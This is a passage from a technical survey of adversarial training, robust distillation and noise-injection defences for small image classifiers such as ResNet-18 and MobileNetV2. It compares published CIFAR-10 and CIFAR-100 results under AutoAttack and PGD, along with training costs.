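Here p(x) is the list of the network's class probabilities. CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image, which is low when the correct class has a high probability. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attack shifts the probabilities and is zero when they stay the same. The attack searches for the largest shift and doesn't use the correct label. It has to start from a slightly noisy image because the gradient of the KL term is zero at the clean image.

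The weight β sets how much a stable answer matters compared with a correct answer on the clean image. In the invented two-class example below, two networks give the correct class the same probability under attack.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class, clean image | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Probability of the correct class, attacked image | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Loss in the basic loop | 0.51 | 0.51 |
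| TRADES loss with β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| TRADES loss with β = 5 | 1.24 | 0.46 |

The basic loop gives the two networks the same loss. With β = 1, TRADES gives a lower loss to A, which is more confident on the clean image. With β = 5, the value that Bartoldson and colleagues used, it gives a lower loss to B, whose answer changes less. A high β therefore tends to favour robustness over clean accuracy.

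The benefit of TRADES for small networks depends on the dataset. *CARD* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared TRADES with the basic loop under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES improved robust accuracy by 1.1 points for a ResNet-18 and 1.4 points for a MobileNetV2. Clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points for the ResNet-18 but rose by a point for the MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-100, TRADES lowered the ResNet-18's robust accuracy from 24.68% to 22.69% and made almost no difference to the MobileNetV2's.

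### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Replacing the ten PGD steps with one FGSM step reduces the computation needed to less than twice that of ordinary training. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, however, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. They were also more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images, which suggests that the FGSM changes made the images easier to classify. FGSM uses the correct label to compute each change, and its full-budget steps produce so little variety that a network can learn to recognise the label from the resulting patterns.

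Later methods tried to make the patterns more varied. Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020), in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, describe one that takes a small random step before FGSM, but it gave little protection against multi-step attacks. Another starts from a random point anywhere within the budget. It could match PGD training, but only with certain step sizes, and networks sometimes lost their robustness suddenly.

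Schwinn and colleagues' own method adds random noise to the image and then takes a full FGSM step, so a pixel value can change by up to twice the budget. This gives more varied examples, but some may no longer look like their original class. They also found that networks trained with the random-start method often resisted PGD but had no robustness to an attack that did not use gradients, a failure that monitoring only PGD accuracy would miss.

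Researchers call the sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it on CIFAR-10 by training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Within one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while the network still resisted FGSM.

Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they match, fell from 0.82 to 0, so the FGSM direction no longer helped find the worst change. The network was now learning from attacks that barely affected it, much like training on clean images. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose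 to 86% during the collapse, so even that attack did not reveal it.

The collapse did not show in the training loss either. Pan moved the weights gradually from a robust version of the network to a collapsed one. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by about three-quarters. Training therefore put almost no pressure on the weights to return to the robust version.

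Proposed remedies include random starting points and a penalty that keeps gradients similar across the neighbourhood of an image. Pan's remedy uses a running average w̄ of the weights w, which the program updates after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

This average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs, so a sudden drift affects it slowly. In Pan's experiment, the averaged network stayed 44% to 46% accurate under PGD throughout the collapse. After each epoch, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on images held out from training. If the accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with the average.

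Resetting the weights does not fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. Pan combined the reset with a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. On CIFAR-10, half of this method's runs collapsed without the reset, but none of the four runs that used the reset did. Those four averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the method scored 27.15%, slightly better than a multi-step method that needs about twice as much computation. Careful single-step training can therefore match multi-step training on a ResNet-18, but the trainer must still regularly test the network against a stronger attack.

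### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training usually avoids this sudden collapse, but robust accuracy on test images can still fall significantly, though more slowly, as training continues (Rice, Wong and Kolter, *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020). Trainers can't detect this robust overfitting from the two figures they normally watch, because it happens while the training loss is still falling and clean accuracy is stable, as Huang, Chen and Lin note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

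The simplest remedy is early stopping. The trainer measures accuracy under PGD after each epoch and keeps the weights from the best one. This check should use images from outside the training and test sets, since choosing the best epoch on the test images would make the final score slightly too high. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* reports results for both the best epoch and the last, which shows whether a method depends on early stopping.

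Early stopping may also explain part of the progress since 2017. Against 20-step PGD, the ResNet-18 that Li, Liu and colleagues trained with the basic loop scored 51.53%, while the wide network of Mądry and colleagues scored 45.8% despite being several times larger. The training schedules also differed, so the gain may have other causes.

Weight averaging helps because it smooths out changes from one update to the next. Bartoldson and colleagues used a decay of 0.995, which averages over about the last 200 updates. It adds no computation or memory on the device, since only the averaged weights go into the finished network.

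More data addresses the cause more directly, because a network cannot memorise images that it sees only once. Huang and colleagues think the most effective remedy so far is arguably to add synthetic images from diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They used up to 50 million such images for CIFAR-10. Training the classifier to also match features inside the diffusion model improved both clean and robust accuracy without slowing down the finished network. But their networks were all large. A very small network may gain less from extra data, since the narrow network of Mądry and colleagues could not fit the original training set.

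### Shrinking a network after robust training

Instead of training a small network, a developer can train a larger one and compress it, for example by pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero. Pruning usually removes the smallest weights, but a small weight can still matter for robustness. HYDRA, which Vikash Sehwag and colleagues published in 2020, learns an importance score for each weight by minimising the adversarial training loss. It keeps the weights with the highest scores and then continues adversarial training on those. Pruning 90% of a ResNet-18 would leave about 1.2 million weights, although the device would also have to store their positions and might not run the network any faster.

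Shrinking a robust network without enough care can destroy much of its robustness. In *ProARD*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab (2025) trained one large network containing over 10¹⁹ smaller ones that all shared its weights. They first picked smaller networks at random during training and then tested 2,000 of them on CIFAR-10. The most accurate was about 13 points below an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on both clean and attacked images.

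Mousavi and colleagues then changed the order of training, beginning with networks that differed only in width and introducing shallower and thinner ones later. This improved accuracy by 13% and robustness by 14% compared with picking networks at random. They also used the largest network as a teacher for the smaller ones, so the method combines compression with distillation. They measured robustness only with PGD, which may have given higher figures than AutoAttack would have.

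Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 8 would shrink a ResNet-18 from 47 megabytes to about 12. If the network also rounds the values passed between its layers, the rounding hides its gradients as JPEG compression does, so a tester should attack it with both BPDA and adversarial examples made for the unquantised network.

### Current scores of directly trained networks

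The table gives recent scores for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the standard AutoAttack. The "basic loop" is PGD training with the ordinary classification loss. Squeeze training reduces the gap between the network's outputs on the worst and the most favourable versions of an image within that budget.

| Network | Training method | Extra or synthetic data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Source |
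|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Basic loop | None | 79.99% | 45.11% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 | TRADES | None | 80.98% | 46.51% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| MobileNetV2 | Squeeze training | None | 80.05% | 47.12% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Basic loop | None | 82.50% | 48.04% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | None | 82.17% | 49.18% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
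| ResNet-18 | Squeeze training | None | 83.43% | 50.01% | Li, Liu and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Single-step with weight reset | None | – | 50.45% | Pan |
| WideResNet-94-16 (not small) | TRADES | Synthetic images; 500 million training samples in total | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |

The last network has more than 316 million parameters and, in 2024, beat the best earlier score on RobustBench by almost three points. The top two ResNet-18 scores are too close to rank, since the choice of 10,000 test images alone gives each a margin of error of about one point.

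Size explains only part of the 23-point gap between the ResNet-18 and the largest network. Li, Liu and colleagues also list a WideResNet-28-10 with squeeze training, which scored 53.77% under AutoAttack. It has about three times as many parameters as the ResNet-18 but scored less than four points higher with the same method. The largest network scored another 20 points higher, but it was also trained on vastly more images. A ResNet-18 trained on millions of synthetic images might therefore score well above 50%, though the scaling formula implies that its size would eventually limit its score.

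## Distilling robustness from a large teacher into a small student

Without extra data, direct training gave a ResNet-18 about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Adversarial distillation tries to raise that figure. A developer trains or downloads a large robust network, the teacher, and then trains the small network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs on attacked images.

### What soft outputs add to labels

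A label gives the student only the correct class, while the teacher's soft output also shows which wrong classes the picture resembles. *DARD* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has an example with five classes, where the label is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the teacher's output is (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05).

A soft output is also easier for the student to match. Training with cross-entropy changes each logit in proportion to the gap between the student's probability and the target. If the student already matches the teacher's five probabilities, training on the soft output does not change the student, but training on the label still pushes the probability of the correct class from 0.7 towards 1. In adversarial training, a network with few parameters may only be able to raise this probability further by memorising the image.

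Training on soft labels does not make a student robust unless the teacher is robust. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues distilled an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2, and both students had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Bojia Zi and colleagues report in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) that artificially smoothed labels do not improve robustness either. Defensive distillation, an older method, trained a second network of the same design on the first one's softened outputs. Its apparent robustness came from gradient masking, and later attacks broke it.

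A student can inherit some robustness from a robust teacher even when it trains only on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with 44.46% accuracy under PGD, into a MobileNetV2 that reached 38.21%. But a more robust teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 56.61%, produced a MobileNetV2 with only 21.69%, so they added attacks to the student's training.

### The losses, from ARD to IGDM

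Their method, Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), minimises this loss:

α · t² · KL(Tᵗ(x) ‖ Sᵗ(x + δ)) + (1 − α) · CE(Sᵗ(x), y)

T and S are the class probabilities of the teacher and the student. The temperature t divides the logits, so a higher t spreads the probability over more classes. A higher t also shrinks the gradients, and the factor t² compensates for this. The change δ comes from a PGD attack that raises the student's cross-entropy loss on the correct label.

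The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the attacked one, so the student learns to match the teacher's clean-image answer on all nearby images. Goldblum and colleagues normally set α to 1, which removes the second term, so the labels only guide the attack. With the same ResNet-18 teacher as before, ARD raised the MobileNetV2 student's accuracy under PGD from 38.21% to 50.22%, which is higher than the teacher's.

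Methods can rank differently under AutoAttack than under PGD. When Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, ARD was more robust than basic adversarial training under PGD (50.71% vs. 49.68%) but less robust under AutoAttack (45.78% vs. 46.63%). Their own method scored 47.75% under AutoAttack. Their teacher was a ResNet-56, which may have been smaller than the student, since the standard CIFAR-10 version has under a million parameters.

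Zi and colleagues' method, Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD), removes the labels altogether. Its attack searches for the point where the student's output differs most from the teacher's output on the clean image. RSLAD then trains the student to match that teacher output on both the clean and the attacked image. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) reports that researchers have in practice set the weight of the clean-image term to zero, because the term reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. The table follows that paper's summary of the losses.

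| Method | What the attack maximises | What the student minimises |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | CE(S(x + δ), y) | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) |
| RSLAD | KL(T(x) ‖ S(x + δ)) | The same quantity |
| AdaAD | KL(T(x + δ) ‖ S(x + δ)) | The same quantity |
| IGDM, used with AdaAD | As in AdaAD | AdaAD's loss, plus a term that matches how the two networks' outputs change around the image |

AdaAD gives the attacked image to the teacher as well as the student, so the attack searches for the point where the two networks disagree most. IGDM adds a term that makes the student's gradients resemble the teacher's without computing those gradients directly.

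A student can also learn from a mix of the labels and the teacher's outputs. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (2022) found that more weight on the labels raised the student's clean accuracy, while more weight on the teacher's outputs raised its robustness. The best compromise was near an equal mix. The paper also found that the student was most robust when the teacher's own training stopped at an intermediate point.

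### When a stronger teacher gives a weaker student

Lee and Chung took 15 robust networks from RobustBench and distilled each into a ResNet-18 using six methods. The table shows the RSLAD results for six of the teachers. For comparison, a ResNet-18 they trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46% under AutoAttack.

| Teacher | Teacher's parameters | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Share of transferable examples |
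|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson) | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Rebuffi) | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 68% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 15% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% | 65% |
| WideResNet-34-10 (Chen) | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98% |
| ResNet-18 (Sehwag) | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% | 37% |

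The student trained with the most robust teacher did worse than one trained without a teacher. Zi and colleagues had noticed that students stop improving beyond a certain teacher strength. Differences in size between teacher and student, the usual explanation, do not fully account for these results, because the two WideResNet-28-10 teachers are equally large and their students differ by 8.5 points. The ResNet-18 teacher, which has the same architecture as the student, also did poorly.

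Lee and Chung's explanation depends on how the teacher responds to the student's adversarial examples. Let δ_S be the change that an attack finds against the student, and δ_T the change that it finds against the teacher. They call an example transferable if

KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x)) ≥ KL(T(x + δ_S) ‖ T(x + δ_T))

The student's adversarial example moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under an attack on the teacher itself as to its output on the clean image. The teacher may still classify this example correctly. For the two teachers tested, accuracy stayed above 94% even on the examples that left the teacher most uncertain.

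If the student's adversarial example barely affects the teacher, the teacher still gives nearly all the probability to one class. Its soft output is then almost a hard label, and the student overfits as it would in ordinary adversarial training. Between their best and last epochs, the students of the Bartoldson and Gowal teachers lost 5.4 and 7.0 points of accuracy under PGD, while those of the Rebuffi and Chen teachers lost 0.2 points or less. Lee and Chung also mixed true labels into the Rebuffi teacher's outputs. As the share of the labels grew, students trained on different halves of the data disagreed more under attack.

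That experiment supports a causal role for the teacher's confidence. The evidence for transferability is weaker, because the measured share of transferable images depends on the student and could partly result from poor distillation. In a more direct test, Lee and Chung trained a student on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs and then continued with only the 4,839 transferable ones. It reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, only slightly below the 44.42% for the full set, so removing the other images did not improve robustness. Continuing with only the other 45,161 images gave 43.05%.

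Their remedy, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), keeps every image and multiplies its loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across the classes. The five-class output above has an entropy of 1.01, while an output with 99% on one class and the rest split evenly has an entropy of 0.07, so the loss on an image with the second output would get about a fourteenth of the weight.

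With the Bartoldson teacher, the ResNet-18 student reached 50.34% accuracy under AutoAttack when trained with SAAD, compared with 44.94% with IGDM. Part of the improvement comes from averaging the weights over the later epochs, which the other methods did not do in the main comparison. With the Gowal teacher, averaging alone raised IGDM from 44.76% to 48.18%, while SAAD reached 50.35%. Early stopping might have narrowed the gap further, since the low baseline scores suggest that Lee and Chung tested the weights from the last epoch.

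Choosing a different teacher helped more than SAAD did. Plain IGDM with the Chen WideResNet-34-10 reached 53.45%, the best result in a comparison of 15 teachers. SAAD is therefore mainly useful to a developer who cannot choose the teacher.

Lee and Chung (2026) bring the student's size back into the explanation in a later paper, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They trained 60 networks of each design and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified at their best epoch. The counts were 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. A large teacher can be confident about many images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. They prove that a simplified two-layer student that cannot represent one of the teacher's features memorises noise in such images if the teacher is confident, but not if the teacher is uncertain.

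One suggestion is to choose a teacher that is uncertain about certain images. This takes less computation than distilling from every candidate, although the developer first has to train several small networks to find the images.

### CGARD: an example that favours the teacher

Two methods from October 2026, both by the same group at Yunnan University, change what the teacher contributes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, look for a second altered image on which the teacher is at least as confident in the correct class as on the clean one. Their method, CGARD, repeats these steps for each training image x:

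1. Make two copies of x, called x_S for the student and x_T for the teacher, and add very slight random noise to each.
2. Compute how far the student's output on x_S is from the teacher's output on x_T, using the average of the KL divergence in both directions.
3. Move every number in both copies by 2/255 in the direction that increases this distance, and pull back any number that has left the 8/255 budget.
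4. Check the teacher's cross-entropy loss on x_T. If it is higher than on the clean image, reset x_T to the clean image.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken ten steps.
6. Update the student to reduce the loss below.

0.3 · KL(T(x_T) ‖ S(x_S)) + 0.7 · KL(T(x_S) ‖ S(x_S))

The first term pulls the student's output on its worst image towards the teacher's output on a favourable one. The second uses the teacher's output on the same attacked image, as AdaAD does. The argument for favourable images is that a lower loss guarantees a larger margin between the teacher's top two logits. If the logits can change only at a limited rate, an attacker must then change the image more to alter the teacher's answer.

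When Li, Liu and colleagues searched for both images together, a ResNet-18 scored 52.46% under AutoAttack. It scored 51.01% when they found x_T first and kept it fixed while attacking the student. With the joint search, using either term of the loss alone gave about 51.8%.

This use of confident outputs seems to conflict with Lee and Chung's finding that confident teachers cause overfitting. Both results may still hold, because CGARD's teacher is a moderately robust WideResNet-34-10, with 54.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 70% of the weight stays on its output for the attacked image. CGARD's experiments use only this teacher design, so they don't test whether favourable images would make overfitting worse with the Bartoldson or Gowal teacher.

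### CARD: a teacher that adapts to the student

In most distillation methods, the teacher stays fixed. CARD, by Li, Liu and colleagues, uses the finished student to adjust the teacher and then trains the student further:

1. Distil the student in the usual way, for example with AdaAD.
2. Freeze the student and train the teacher for 20 epochs with the loss below.
3. Freeze the adjusted teacher and train the same student for another 30 epochs with the original distillation method.

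KL(S(x) ‖ T(x_adv)) + λ · KL(S(x_inv) ‖ T(x))

x_adv is the altered image on which the teacher's output differs most from the student's output on the clean image. The first term trains the teacher so that its output on x_adv matches the student's output on the clean image. x_inv is the image after a change, within the budget, that lowers the student's loss. The second term trains the teacher so that its output on the clean image matches the student's output on x_inv. In the first round λ is 0.2, so the first term has more weight.

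Li, Liu and colleagues prove a condition under which a weaker network doesn't pass its mistakes on to a stronger one. If the student's probability for the correct class exceeds its next highest by m, and the KL divergence between the two networks is below m²/2, then the teacher also chooses the correct class. In the five-class example, m is 0.6, so the divergence must be below 0.18. The proof doesn't cover images that the student misclassifies. The reversed attack makes these less common, and the student correctly classified over 96% of the images altered by this attack.

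The adjusted teacher improved only slightly, from 58.32% to 59.10% under a ten-step attack. Much of the student's gain came from the additional training. On CIFAR-100, a MobileNetV2 trained with AdaAD scored 25.55% under AutoAttack. Another round of training with the unchanged teacher raised this to 26.15%, while CARD, which uses the adjusted teacher, reached 26.40%. Adjusting the teacher therefore accounts for 0.25 points of the 0.85-point gain.

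The kind of adjustment matters more. Adjusting the teacher with the true labels alone lowered a ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy from 27.80% to 23.64%, even though the student's clean accuracy rose. This fits Lee and Chung's account, since training on labels should make a teacher more confident.

Some methods train the teacher and student together. PeerAiD trains a tutor network alongside the student. In ProARD, the shared-weight method of Mousavi and colleagues, the teacher changes whenever the students do. ProARD can supply students of many sizes for different devices, while CARD refines one teacher for one student. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried updating the teacher and student together, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points compared with training them in separate stages but barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack.

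### Results, and whether the gains exceed the noise

The table compares CIFAR-10 students at a budget of 8/255. The SAAD row comes from Lee and Chung, and the other rows from the two papers by Li, Liu and colleagues. In the table, CARD starts from AdaAD with IGDM.

| Method | Teacher | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | MobileNetV2, clean | MobileNetV2, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
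| Squeeze training | None | 83.43% | 50.01% | 80.05% | 47.12% |
| ARD | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.29% | 50.01% | 81.80% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | WideResNet-34-10 | 82.98% | 51.49% | 83.11% | 50.28% |
| AdaAD | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.28% | 52.02% | 83.86% | 49.95% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | WideResNet-34-10 | 83.78% | 52.65% | 81.48% | 50.34% |
| CGARD | WideResNet-34-10 | 82.96% | 52.46% | 82.19% | 50.86% |
| CARD | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.06% | 53.10% | 81.73% | 50.37% |
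| SAAD | WideResNet-94-16 | 84.27% | 50.34% | 82.04% | 49.88% |

The best distilled students beat squeeze training by 3.1 points for ResNet-18 and 3.7 for MobileNetV2. RSLAD, from 2021, already achieved about half of the ResNet-18 gain and most of the MobileNetV2 gain. The ResNet-18 trained with CARD comes within 1.3 points of its teacher, which has about four times as many parameters.

Differences among the recent methods are much smaller. CGARD's paper reports gains of 0.44 to 0.72 points over the best competing method in four settings (each of the two students on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). This comparison omits IGDM, although CARD's paper lists IGDM results with a teacher that has the same scores. With IGDM included, CGARD is 0.19 points behind for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and leads by 0.22 to 0.52 points in the other three settings. Under transfer attacks, CGARD leads the next best method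 by 0.01 to 0.18 points.

The CGARD paper does not report how much its results vary across repeated runs. Lee and Chung trained each of their CIFAR-10 students three times, and the standard deviation under AutoAttack ranged from 0.03 to 0.60 points. If both methods in a comparison have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42 points. A gain would then have to exceed about 0.83 points to be significant at the 95% level, and none of CGARD's gains does. If each method's standard deviation were 0.15 points, the threshold would be about 0.42 points. All four reported gains would exceed it, but once IGDM is included, only the 0.52-point lead would.

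Many of Lee and Chung's students overfitted, so training with a milder teacher may vary less from run to run. But scores also differ between the two papers by Li, Liu and colleagues. Most of the older methods have identical scores in both, but the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES scores 49.18% in one and 47.63% in the other. This gap, which may come from a different run or a different setting, is more than twice CGARD's largest gain. Ranking CGARD and CARD would take several runs of each method, including IGDM.

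### What the teacher costs

Distillation requires a robust teacher. A developer can download one for CIFAR-10 from RobustBench, but a camera with its own set of classes needs a teacher trained for that task, and adversarially training a large network takes a lot of compute. The developer can then use the same teacher to train many students.

The teacher also slows down the student's training, by an amount that depends on how the attack uses it. ARD and RSLAD use only the teacher's output on the clean image, which stays the same throughout the attack. AdaAD computes a gradient through the teacher at each of the ten steps. Lee and Chung measured the training speed on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card, and the last column gives the time for their 200 epochs.

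| Method | Epochs per hour | Peak memory | Time for 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 17.76 | 4.7 GB | 11 hours |
| RSLAD | 10.93 | 4.7 GB | 18 hours |
| SAAD | 4.83 | 26.3 GB | 41 hours |
| AdaAD | 1.23 | 26.8 GB | 163 hours |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 1.17 | 26.8 GB | 171 hours |

SAAD is faster than AdaAD because it computes the teacher's gradient only once, at the clean image, and then uses a linear approximation to estimate how the teacher's output changes. CGARD, like AdaAD, needs a teacher gradient at every step, and it trains for 300 epochs. That would take about ten days at AdaAD's measured speed, though a smaller teacher would shorten the training time. CARD adds 20 epochs of teacher training and 30 of student training to whichever method it starts from. For a developer with one graphics card, RSLAD may be the better choice, since it scores only 1.6 points lower than CARD on ResNet-18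 and almost matches it on MobileNetV2.

None of this cost reaches the phone or camera, because the developer installs only the student.

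## Adding randomness inside the network

Adversarial training and distillation produce a network that always gives the same output for the same image. An attacker who has the weights can therefore compute exact gradients and test each change to an image on the same function that will classify the final version. Several defences remove this certainty by drawing new random weights or activations at every pass.

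### What the attacker loses and what averaging wins back

Let z stand for all the random numbers used in one forward pass. A white-box attacker knows the weights and the distribution of z, but not the values the network will draw when it classifies the finished adversarial image. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient g(z) only for other draws. Part of that gradient is common to all draws, and the rest is specific to one draw and does not help against another.

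EOT averages the gradient over k draws, so the parts that differ between draws largely cancel. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019) points out that an attacker who knows the noise distribution can average the loss or the logits in the same way.

The number of draws needed depends on how similar the gradients are. Suppose they all have the same length, and two of them typically have a cosine similarity of ρ. The cosine similarity between an average of k gradients and the exact average is then about

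√(ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k))

If ρ is 0.1, a single draw gives 0.32, 25 draws give 0.86 and 100 draws give 0.96. If ρ is 0.01, 25 draws give 0.45. Strong noise therefore slows an attack, but a white-box attacker can average the draws on their own computer, where no query limit applies.

Noise can still give real protection if the draws differ so much that no single change to the input fools most of them, because an attacker who averages over draws then cannot find such a change. Training with noise may also smooth the average loss. To detect either benefit, a tester has to attack with enough draws and compare the result with that for the same network trained without noise.

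### Random Self-Ensemble: noise before every convolution

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, put a noise layer before each convolution. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Random Self-Ensemble (RSE) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the image and 0.1 to the input of every later convolution. It runs the network n times, each time with new noise εⱼ, and adds up the class probabilities:

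p = Σⱼ f(x; w, εⱼ)

The class with the highest total is the answer.

RSE trains with this noise but without adversarial examples. Each update reduces the loss of a single noisy pass. This also improves the average prediction over several passes, because its loss is never higher than the average of their losses. For example, if the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 in one pass and 0.4 in another, the average loss is 0.51, while the loss for the average probability, 0.65, is 0.43.

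Liu and colleagues explain the robustness by expanding the loss for small noise:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the noise, and Tr sums its diagonal entries. The first-order term vanishes because the noise has zero mean, so training penalises curvature. The paper then treats this penalty as a limit on how fast the loss can change with the image. That step assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

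The network has to train with the noise. When Liu and colleagues added it only at inference, the accuracy of a VGG-16, an older network larger than ResNet-18, fell to about 20% on clean images. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that noise of 0.02 on the input and the activations reduced a network's accuracy to chance, although training with noise restored its clean accuracy. Noise of the same size on the image alone does much less damage. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise for Defending Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reports that it lowered a ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.34% to 87.56%, while the ResNet-20 with RSE scored 83.40%.

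Liu and colleagues tested RSE with a Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack that took the noise into account. A higher value of the attack's constant c allows larger changes to the image. At c = 0.01, the VGG-16 with RSE kept 90.00% accuracy, compared with 30.38% without a defence. At c = 0.1 the figures were 67.19% and 3.56%, and at c = 0.2 they were 34.75% and 2.19%. In the same evaluation, adversarial training with PGD, the standard method, did slightly better than RSE but took about ten times longer to train.

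Combining 50 passes by vote raised accuracy by about 8 points over a single pass under weak attacks, but lowered it under the strongest ones. When an attack fools most passes, the vote discards the correct answer that a single pass would occasionally give by chance.

### Parametric Noise Injection: learned noise scales

RSE's noise levels are set by hand. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose them. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) changes each value vᵢ in a layer to

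ṽᵢ = vᵢ + α · ηᵢ, with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

The values can be weights, activations or the image itself. σ is the standard deviation of the layer's values, and α is a noise scale that the whole layer shares. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and α is 0.146, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.015. Training treats each ηᵢ as a constant when it computes the gradient for α:

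∂L/∂α = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ṽᵢ) · ηᵢ

With ordinary training, every noise scale α in a ResNet-20 shrank to below 0.01, because noise makes the training images harder to fit. Rakin and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked images. The scales in the first five layers then settled between 0.049 and 0.771, while most of the others stayed close to zero. The noise had to be active while PGD generated the training examples. When it was turned off during that step, one α grew to 5.856, and accuracy fell to 71.00% on clean images and 18.11% under attack.

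A weakness of this training objective is that training can lower the loss without making the network more robust. PGD makes each example using noisy gradients, and the network then classifies that example with new noise, so training can also lower the loss by learning noise that makes the attack less effective.

Under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, PNI on the weights raised the ResNet-20's accuracy from 39.14% to 45.94%. Clean accuracy rose from 83.84% to 84.89%. Noise on the activations or the image gave smaller gains, with accuracy under PGD between 43% and 44%. When Rakin and colleagues switched off the weight noise at inference, accuracy under PGD dropped to 31.45%, well below that of the network trained without noise.

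The smallest network depended most on its noise. With the noise off, ResNet-20 was 7.5 points less robust than its adversarially trained counterpart. The gap was 2.3 points for a version four times as wide, with 4.3 million parameters. PNI did not help the wider ResNet-20 against the C&W attack, which needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.97 either way. For a ResNet-18, PNI raised the required change from 2.39 to 2.63.

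Rakin and colleagues denied that gradient masking explained the gain. They used a checklist of five warning signs from the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change fail to reach 100% success.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
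5. A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

PNI showed none of them, and it still outperformed ordinary adversarial training against 100-step PGD. But taking more steps does not replace averaging gradients over the noise at each step. With a step size of 2/255, eight steps can move a pixel value from one edge of the perturbation budget to the other, so its final position depends mostly on the latest noisy gradients.

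Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with EOT in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts. The table shows PNI on the weights with one α per layer.

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | PGD, 1 draw per gradient | PGD, 25 draws per gradient |
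|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Without noise | 82.90% | 65.44% | Same, as nothing is random |
| 2/255 | With PNI | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | Same, as nothing is random |
| 4/255 | With PNI | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

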